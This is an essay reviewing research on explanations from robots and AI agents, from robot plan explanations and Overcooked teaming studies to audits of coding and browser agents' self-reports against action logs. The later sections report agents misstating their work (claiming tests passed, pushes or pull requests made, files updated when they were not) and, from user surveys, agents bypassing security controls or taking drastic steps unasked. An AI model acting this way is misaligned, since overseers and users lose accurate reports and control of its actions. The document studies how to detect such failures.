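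In this example, the person doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A search program looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal. Here, it is enough to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns more about the robot. If they later hear that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate crouching step, and the robot's plan will look wrong again until they learn the third fact. Explaining all the differences at once avoids this problem but takes longer, and most of them may be irrelevant to the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues also define an intermediate kind, the shortest explanation that no later correction can invalidate.

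In a follow-up study with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) examined what people choose to explain. Participants played a robot in a collapsed building. They had an accurate map and explained 12 routes to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's outdated map. The 12 people who only had to show that a route was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference, while the 10 who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimal explanations. The maps were small and nobody was in a hurry, so the preference for full explanations may not carry over to a busy workplace. Participants were also less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary, and many added written comments.

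The method makes strong assumptions. The 2017 algorithm needs the person's model in the same formal language as the robot's, and assumes that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps the same basic definition and treats the person's model as something the robot has to estimate. A learned agent adds another difficulty, because it may act without an explicit model of its actions and their costs. Engineers could write one, but they would have to check that it matches what the policy does.

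A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by following the plan people expect. That plan may be worse than the one the robot would otherwise choose, and it could cause the Fetch robot to fall over.

### When people want an explanation

People would soon tire of an agent that explained every action. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos of robots succeeding, making errors or being unable to do something, and rated how the robot should respond. An explanation of why the robot acted as it did was among the two highest-rated responses in every situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations.

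When a robot clearly fails at a task, it is hard to satisfy people's demand for an explanation with gestures. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a Baxter robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. The six conditions differed in how the robot moved its arm and whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in every condition, but what they wanted explained varied. For example, if the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed.

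People seem more likely to want an explanation when a robot surprises them, even if nothing has gone wrong. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, described a kitchen robot to 33 people. In one scenario, someone asks the robot to load used cups into the dishwasher, and it opens the dishwasher before going to the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Under the fitted model, about 42 per cent of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with 71 per cent of those one point higher on the scale.

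Participants also rated six types of explanation. Those that gave the key circumstances, such as the robot being unable to open the dishwasher with its hands full, averaged 4.38 out of 5, while those that gave only the robot's overall goal averaged 1.59. The kitchen descriptions had already told participants what the task was, which may explain the apparent conflict with Gyevnar and colleagues' finding that people value purposes. A stated goal is much more useful to someone trying to work out where a car is going than to someone who gave the robot its task.

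Wang and colleagues turn these results into a simple rule for when to explain an action. The program keeps a list of the actions a person expects after each action. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the program explains it and adds it to the list, so it doesn't explain the same sequence again. This could work with a learned agent whose actions have names. But one explanation may not be enough, because a person who has learned why the robot opens an empty dishwasher first may still be puzzled when it opens a full one.

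People also have questions when a robot has done nothing surprising. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched or read about household robots at work. The largest category, at 21.4 per cent, was about details of how the robot had done the task. Participants rated questions about how it would handle hypothetical difficulties and how it made sure its actions were correct as the most important. "Why" questions ranked second-lowest in importance. This is compatible with people wanting reasons after errors, because most of the scenarios showed robots succeeding. Novices asked relatively more about what the robot had done and the state of the room, while people with more experience of robots asked more about difficult situations and how it made decisions.

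Answering people's questions about an agent can help them understand it. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) found that people understood an automated vehicle's decisions better with interactive text answers than by only watching it drive. Unlike a passenger, someone carrying a table with a robot doesn't have time to ask questions and read the answers.

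### Speaking, waiting or staying silent

Of the 30 people surveyed for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 believed that an automated vehicle would gain their trust if it could explain its actions. People's responses during a ride are more mixed. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) used a virtual-reality headset to put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated self-driving car. Each person rode with two voice systems. One announced every event immediately. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, according to rules the researchers had set in advance. The table gives average ratings out of 7, listing the system that announced every event before the selective one.

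| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective system | Interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68, 1.49 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90, 1.63 | 3.85, 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | Immediate | 1.90, 2.46 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | Delayed | 4.02, 2.56 | 3.98, 4.22 |
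| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.34, 2.51 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.39, 2.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

Waiting made the messages about the arrival time and the drop-off point less intrusive with no significant loss of usefulness, and passengers judged the timing more appropriate. Silence also reduced interruption, but passengers who could see the pedestrian for themselves still found the spoken message much more useful than none. One explained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Average trust in the two systems' decisions about when to speak was almost identical, at 4.95 and 4.96. Passengers who already trusted automated vehicles were more favourable to the selective system, and this trust had a correlation of 0.79 with how appropriate they found it.

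The emergency-vehicle row is a useful check on these ratings because both systems played the same recording at the same moment. Passengers still rated the selective system's message as significantly more intrusive, by about half a point. The other messages may have affected their judgement, so small differences elsewhere deserve little weight. The drops in interruption for the other five events were much larger, between 1.5 and 2.3 points. Each event had only one selective response, so the study can't show whether a short delay would have worked better than silence for the pedestrian.

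The messages were recordings tied to scripted events, so they were always correct. If passengers in a real car are to take "pedestrian ahead" as evidence that the car has detected a pedestrian, the message needs to come from the system that controls the brakes. A separate component that describes the camera image could announce a pedestrian the driving policy had missed.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a language model to decide when the car should explain its actions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning picks the manoeuvre, and the language model receives a description of it, the passenger's latest request and a summary of the scene. The model must call for an explanation only if the manoeuvre clearly conflicts with or delays the request, and does so for a clear safety reason, such as slowing down when the passenger has asked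 to go faster. This would prevent many unnecessary explanations. But taken literally, the rule also prevents an explanation when the car slows down for no clear reason, which is when a passenger would most want to know why.

### Building a house in Minecraft

Passengers have little to do, so interrupting them is less disruptive than interrupting someone who shares the work. Before the study of editable trees in *Overcooked*, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations in *Minecraft*, where players gather materials and build with them. A person and an agent had to build a four-level house from 89 objects as quickly as possible. The agent could collect materials and craft some items, but only the person could build.

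The agent's policy consisted of two small, hand-written decision trees. The first inferred what the person was doing, and the second used the result to choose the agent's next action. Each had four possible outcomes, and the second tree changed between the five phases of the job. The researchers compared three displays: no explanation, a short status phrase giving the trees' current outputs, and the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted. All participants could also see the game from the agent's point of view.

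The first experiment tested situation awareness. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The researchers interrupted them every two minutes with multiple-choice questions about what was happening, how the agent made decisions and what it would do next.

| What the questions tested | Status phrase compared with nothing | Trees compared with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the current situation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
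| Understanding the agent's decisions | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Predicting its behaviour | No significant improvement reported | Better (p < 0.05) |

People could apparently see what was happening from the agent's viewpoint alone. The trees helped them predict the agent's behavior because they showed the conditions for actions it had not yet taken, whereas the status phrase covered only its current choice.

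In the second experiment, 30 other people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of *Minecraft*, played with the agent themselves. They first built the house alone, then built it three more times, once with each display, in random order. They believed they were working with three different agents, although the policy never changed. Half saw only how the agent chose its actions, and half also saw its guess about what they were doing.

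The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided the players into 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation or with the trees (p < 0.05 for each). The trees gave novices no measurable advantage over no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without (p < 0.05), and slower when the display included the agent's guess about them than when it did not (p < 0.05).

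Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already knew roughly what a helpful partner would do, so reading the display took more time than it saved. This is plausible, and it would explain why extra information slowed them further. But the groups were small, the researchers formed them after seeing the building times, and the reported p-values were not all far below the usual threshold. The pattern needs a test in which researchers classify players before the experiment.

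The players' opinions did not match their building times. Overall, players felt closer to the agent with the tree display than to the agent with no explanation, and rated it as more intelligent and a better teammate. Those who saw only how the agent chose its actions also trusted it more with the tree display. A company that chose a display by questionnaire would probably pick the tree display, even though it did not speed up novices and was part of what slowed down experts.

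The explanations were unusually reliable because the policy was hand-written and the trees on the screen were the ones controlling the agent. Paleja and colleagues had also tuned the trees in a pilot study with 30 people to make the agent highly cooperative, so players had little need to catch mistakes. An explanation that slows down an expert working with a dependable agent might still be worth reading if the agent were less reliable.

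### A learned partner that announces its next task

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, ran a similar test with a learned policy in Overcooked-AI. At every time step, the top layer of their two-layer agent, a manager network, selects one of twelve tasks, such as "place onion in pot", and a second network chooses the moves that carry it out. The explanations come directly from the manager's choice, so they need no surrogate.

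In a pilot study with eight graduate students, a constant stream of these choices overwhelmed people. The researchers therefore limited messages to four kinds of moment:

- The person is standing in or near the agent's path.
- The agent has chosen a task essential to finishing a soup, such as adding the last onion.
- The agent has travelled a set distance since its last message.
- The manager has switched to a new task.

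The program also left at least six seconds between messages. Of the 38 participants, 14 read the messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, 10 heard the same words from a speech synthesiser, and 14 received no explanations. Each written message stayed on screen for four seconds. Everyone played four 80-second games in Counter Circuit, the kitchen where it helps to pass onions across the counter.

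The average score was 114.17 with explanations and 125.00 without. The difference, about half a soup, was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Scores were similar for text (112.86) and speech (116.00), and the workload participants reported did not differ significantly between the two.

The difference was not significant, but the explanations may still have had an effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about 25 points worse with explanations to about 4 points better. The data are therefore compatible with a loss of more than one soup per game, no effect, or a very small gain. They count against a large benefit, at least for this agent, this kitchen and these players, most of whom had a lot of experience with video games.

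The sample was too small to detect modest effects reliably. Fernandes and Sardinha calculate that it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.86 standard deviations, or roughly 18 points. If the true loss were the 11 points they observed, an experiment of this size would miss it about two times in three. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would require roughly 60 people with explanations and 60 without.

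The same caution applies to how quickly scores improved. They rose by an average of 11.2 points per game with speech, 8.0 with text and 4.6 with neither. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.151). Scores can also rise faster because they started lower, for example if people needed a game or two to get used to the messages.

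Text and speech did differ in how much people noticed. Several people in the text group overlooked the messages until later games because they were watching the middle of the screen. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how reading such explanations affects people. People could hear speech without looking away from the game, but it also made the agent's inconsistencies harder to ignore.

### Intentions that change mid-action

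The manager does not commit to a plan. It chooses a task again at every step, ten times a second, so it makes about 60 choices in the six seconds between messages. If the chance of switching tasks were only 5 per cent at each step, an announced task would still be current a second later just 60 per cent of the time. A message such as "I'll place onion in pot" can therefore be accurate when it appears but wrong before the person has acted on it. One participant in the text group told Fernandes and Sardinha that in the last two games the agent repeatedly announced one task and then did another.

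The six-second gap makes this worse. If the manager switches tasks one second after a message, the program can't announce the change for another five seconds. The person may spend that time waiting at the counter for an onion that isn't coming. A shorter gap would allow corrections but bring back the stream of messages that overwhelmed people in the pilot.

People who heard the messages rated their bond with the agent at 3.23 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for those who read them and 4.65 for those who received none. Of the 13 scales, only this one differed significantly between the groups after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.003). Fernandes and Sardinha argue that speech makes an agent seem like a partner whose statements are commitments, so people feel let down when it does something else. The experiment didn't test this explanation, because it didn't vary how often the agent abandoned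 an announced task. The synthetic voice also differed between browsers, so some people may instead have disliked the sound.

The finding also depends on how the researchers analysed the data. An earlier conference abstract by Fernandes and Sardinha gives the same game scores from the same number of participants, but reports no significant effects on any of these ratings. The speech group had only ten people, so another experiment should confirm the result before designers give up on speech.

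It nevertheless fits the contrast with *Minecraft*, where players liked the agent better when it displayed its trees. That agent followed fixed rules within each phase of the job, and its display showed what would make it act differently. The *Overcooked* messages stated the agent's current choice but not the conditions that might change it. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so they can't establish that stability caused the different results.

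Developers could test several remedies that would not change how the agent plays. The program could hold back a message until the manager had chosen the same task for, say, half a second, or let an urgent correction override the six-second limit. Developers could also use recordings to measure how often the agent finishes each kind of task it announces, and have the program leave out announcements that usually turn out to be wrong.

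Fernandes and Sardinha propose a deeper change, making the manager commit to a task for longer than one step. People could then divide the work with the agent instead of only hearing about its latest choice. But an agent that has committed to bringing an onion may carry on after its partner has filled the pot, so developers would have to find out how long a commitment can last before the team's score begins to fall.

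## Records and self-reports of language-model agents

The messages in Fernandes and Sardinha's *Overcooked* experiment came directly from the agent's choice of task, so each was accurate when it appeared. A language-model agent's announcements and its account of the finished work are not guaranteed to be accurate, because the model generates them the same way it generates any other text. The user may also read that account long after the work has ended.

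### One task, three records

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a website that logs people out too soon. The session leaves three records:

| Record | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The language model | "I'll read the settings, raise the timeout, then run the tests." |
| Action log | The software around the model | Read the settings file; changed the timeout from 10 to 60 minutes; searched the test files for "timeout" |
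| Self-report | The language model | "Raised the timeout to 60 minutes. All tests pass." |

The log supports the claim about the timeout but not the claim about the tests, because the agent searched the test files without running them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a real session with the same problem. The agent reported that all tests passed, but every command it had run was a text search.

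The software logs tool calls as they happen, so the model can't leave one out or describe it more favourably. But the log can still be incomplete. A single logged command may run a script that changes a hundred files. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) also notes that the recording points in an agent's software may not catch every kind of tool call. The log also doesn't record why the agent acted.

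Users usually see a trace, which mixes logged actions with the model's descriptions of them, so they can easily mistake one for the other. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched someone use a browser agent to order pizza and side dishes. The trace listed three items as added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the website's cart held only two.

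### Written reasoning

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text can be useful evidence because it becomes part of the input for the model's next output, so a mistake such as a misread flight date will probably carry over into later actions. It may also reveal an intention that no log would contain, such as to skip tests because they are slow. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts written reasoning among the strongest current sources of oversight.

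An agent's written reasoning may omit something that influenced its action. Suppose an agent is choosing between two software packages, and a comment in the project's files recommends one of them. The agent picks that package and writes only about its speed and licence. A researcher can delete the comment and run the task again several times. If the agent now usually picks the other package, the comment influenced its choice and the reasoning left this out. If the agent still usually picks the same package, the test is less informative, because it rules out only one possible omission.

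*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) cites findings that even highly capable models produce unfaithful explanations. It describes how a shopper could be misled by a summary that presents a product as meeting every requirement when the agent had failed to apply the right filters and missed a better one. The reasoning would be sensible, and only the record of the agent's actions would reveal the problem.

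Developers often have little reasoning to read. Only 11.5 per cent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contained any, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, so it was probably a summary. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

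### What self-reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared plans, logs and reports from 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded in their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, and 82.9 per cent of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A small Claude model split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. Simple rules then matched claims to logged actions, and the model judged the claims that the rules couldn't match.

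Omission is the share of the log that the report doesn't mention:

omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by a claim) / (all logged actions)

The report on the website timeout has one claim that matches one of three logged actions, so its omission is 0.67. Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, which means a report mentioned about one in eleven logged actions on average.

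This omission rate is high largely because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so "Read all twelve configuration files" would count as mentioning one action. A report with four claims about 59 actions therefore can't have an omission rate below 0.93, however well the agent chose what to mention.

Many of the missing actions may not matter to a reader. Zhang, Hwang and Nam's team examined 96 web-browsing runs and judged that only 25 per cent of the steps were needed to check the answer. The other steps included loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts. Coding sessions may differ, but the average of 0.906 doesn't measure how often reports leave out actions that a reviewer needs, which a developer would want to know.

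Recoverability measures how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the report. The researchers gave a model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and executing. They compared this list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing entries. The average score was 0.202 and the median was 0.143.

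This score also depends heavily on length. If a session has 59 actions and the reader lists five, all correctly, F1 is 2 × 5 / (5 + 59), or 0.16. The model was instructed not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, whereas a developer could reasonably guess that an agent read a file before editing it. A correct entry gives only the type of action, not the file or command.

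In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's regression, omission was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code (p < 0.001). They nevertheless write in their abstract that omission did not depend on whether people later had to correct the work. Sparse reports are normal, and the difference is so small that they give a developer almost no warning that something went wrong.

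### The measure that failed

To estimate how many claims in the reports were false, the researchers had a model check each one against the log. It found no support for 35.3 per cent of them. A human coder then checked 99 of the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 67 per cent of these claims, but the coder accepted only 36 per cent.

The model and the human agreed on 56 per cent of the claims. Given how often each accepted a claim, they would have agreed on about 45 per cent by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. In most of the disagreements, the model gave the agent credit and the human did not. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore report the 35.3 per cent but draw no conclusion from it. The true share is probably higher, but the hand-coded sample can't be used to estimate it because the researchers chose those claims to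 cover each type of verdict.

The hand coding found examples of unsupported claims. One agent reported pushing its changes to a remote server, although its log ended with commands that only displayed the changes. Another said it had opened a new pull request (a proposal to merge code) but had only inspected existing work. Other reports gave exact counts, such as 62 new tests, that nothing in the log confirmed.

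### Drifting back to the plan

Agents dropped an average of 27.7 per cent of the steps in their plans. Dropping a step isn't a fault in itself, since an agent may learn something that makes the step unnecessary, and departures from the plan did not predict whether developers later changed the code. But readers could miss these departures if a report describes the plan instead of the work done.

To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each record to a sequence of action types. They measured how much of the report R appears, in the same order, in the plan P and in the log L:

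repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in order, and |R| is the length of the report. A positive repair value means the report resembles the plan more than the log. Suppose the agent with the timeout task had stopped after editing the settings. The plan would be read, write, execute, and the log would be read, write. The report would be write, execute. The whole report appears in the plan but only half of it in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

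Median repair across the 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose with the share of the plan that the agent had failed to carry out in order (rank correlation 0.55). Median repair was negative in sessions that followed the plan completely. In the sessions that departed most from the plan, the reports resembled the plan more than the work.

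Part of this pattern follows from the formula. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be positive. The highest possible value rises as more of the plan is missing from the log. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect. The formula allows positive values but doesn't require them, so the drift may well be real, though its size is uncertain. Researchers could estimate it by pairing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session and checking how much of the correlation remains.

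The action types are also too broad to catch some false reports. In the original version of the timeout task, the agent searched the test files with a shell command. The study counts both such a search and running the tests as executing, so repair would be zero even though the report's most important claim is false.

### Checking a browser agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on how well people find an agent's mistakes, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft browser-agent interface that shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries and screenshots.

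In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and could step in at any time. The researchers counted wrong results in 16 of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks. One task was to work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and several doubted the agent's process but decided not to check.

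The second study tried three shorter displays. People saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was right.

| Display | Content | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | A short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

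Each display came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People's comments suggest that the flowchart also contributed. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows a reasonable process even when the agent has carried out a step badly.

The researchers therefore focused the third study on the specification. The new interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong.

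| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to judge, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time to judge, wrong answers that people caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence out of 7, wrong answers that people missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

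The effect sizes give each difference relative to the spread of the results, corrected for small samples. The intervals are wide, and the one for finding errors faster includes zero.

The small gain in accuracy came from people rejecting fewer correct answers. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new one. People who missed a mistake were more confident with the new interface.

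The ticks may have contributed to this confidence. One participant said the tick made the system seem completely certain. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong, so a green tick could appear beside a requirement the agent had not met. A display like this repeats the agent's errors and makes them look as if somebody had checked them.

### Checking code that looks fine

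Programmers have an advantage over people checking web searches, because they can run the agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 programmers used this advantage. Each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

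One task was to add up a customer's charges. The agent's code passed the checks even though it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Most of the others did some checking before they went wrong:

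| Stage reached | Number of tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed two more defects without targeted checking. The largest loss came from generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, people saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

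Programmers' confidence did not predict their success. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. People who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher on the task they got right. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed, compared with 5.8 on those they missed. Programmers with more Python experience did better, but experience with AI agents did not help.

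After the first three tasks, all participants saw how their solutions had actually performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent, even though they were no more likely to do extra checks. Their checks were better aimed, and they understood the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since the study had no group without feedback.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between (p = 0.046). Only six people worked through the second sequence, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent. Overall, programmers fixed about four in ten silent defects, whether they came before or after the visible one.

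### What users say they notice

Researchers choose the defects in laboratory tasks. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) instead searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for failures that users complained about. They studied how agents handled the work entrusted to them and excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable enough. They sorted the failures into 23 types, and a language model then found 6,623 examples in 4,367 posts.

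Misrepresentation made up 17.3 per cent of the examples. The most common form was reporting actions the agent had not taken, which accounted for 10.3 per cent of all examples. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged. These percentages reflect what people post about, not how often agents fail. Most of the posts came from communities devoted to coding or to running models at home.

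The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios, each illustrating one type of failure. Each participant rated five types for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Participants tended to expect the more serious types to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated false reports of completed actions, bypassing security controls and taking drastic steps without asking as both more serious and harder to notice.

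These are opinions about scenarios, so they can't show how often people would catch a false report. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so this pattern would appear even if most false reports went undetected. Memory was also a poor guide, since only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure of this kind before seeing any scenarios.

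Participants tended to propose checking the work themselves in response to misrepresentation. They also mentioned checking after other failures. For example, one participant whose agent went beyond its task now looks at the code changes before accepting them instead of relying on the agent's summary.

### Linking claims to the log

Several new tools aim to make this checking easier by attaching evidence to each claim. LEDGER runs alongside a coding agent and turns the session into a graph. Ordinary software copies the log into records. A language model then groups the records into steps and phases and adds labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer starts from a claim and follows the links back to the command or file behind it. For the timeout report, the claim that all tests pass should have no link to a test run.

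Whether the gap appears depends on the language model that draws the links. If the model counts the search of the test files as a test, the graph will support a false claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's model made many mistakes of this sort when it matched claims to logs, though a stronger model may do better. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the risk by describing the links as an interpretation, and they let reviewers open the original records. Their evidence is two worked examples, an analysis of air-quality data and a coding task, which show how the tool works but not whether reviewers find more errors with it.

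HANSEL does something similar for web agents. Say an agent has searched for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. HANSEL picks out the pages the answer relied on and reopens them with the agent's search terms, filters and scroll position restored. A user who sees that the agent searched the wrong place can correct the search on the spot. On the 96 browsing runs, human annotators had marked 80.2 per cent of HANSEL's picks as evidence, and HANSEL found 86.3 per cent of the pages they had marked. It therefore missed about one relevant page in seven, and a missed page could contain the agent's mistake.

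In a study with 14 people, Zhang and colleagues found that HANSEL significantly reduced the time and effort of checking. The comparison covers only tasks that people completed correctly, so it doesn't show that they caught more errors. The browser study gives reason for caution, because its new interface also seemed to speed up successful checks without increasing their number.

A third tool writes the explanation itself. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, split the user's goal into separate requirements and ask three questions about each one at every step:

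- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Is there evidence for this in text the agent produced?
- Is there evidence in what a tool or website returned?

A language model proposes the answers and must cite the part of the trace that supports each "yes". Ordinary code rejects citations to entries that don't exist or are the wrong kind. If the agent treats a requirement as settled and neither sort of evidence exists, the tool labels it "ungrounded". The final explanation may use only what has passed these checks.

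The researchers used 32 traces to compare these explanations with ones a model wrote directly from the trace. Human evaluators rated 46 per cent of the direct explanations as unfaithful to the trace, and none of the full method's. This is better evidence than two worked examples, but the researchers assessed the quality of the explanations and did not test whether readers could use them to find an agent's mistakes. All the tasks were questions to answer with tools.

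The tool also accepts the agent's own text as evidence. If the coding agent had written "the tests pass" in a note to itself, the claim could be labelled "self grounded", which the method counts as agreement between behaviour and evidence. A developer would need to look specifically for requirements with no outside evidence.

A much simpler check might be enough for some claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark any reported outcome that no logged action verified. A short program could look for a test command after the last edit and flag the claim "all tests pass" if it found none. It would catch the false claim about the timeout without relying on a language model's judgment.

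It would not catch the refund defect, because the code did pass the supplied checks and the log would support a report that said so. The programmer needed to know that no check covered refunds. Listing each of the task's requirements beside the tests that cover it could reveal this. This differs from the ticks in the browser study, because an untested requirement would stay blank whatever the agent reported. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest highlighting untested requirements in this way, but they have not yet tried it with programmers.
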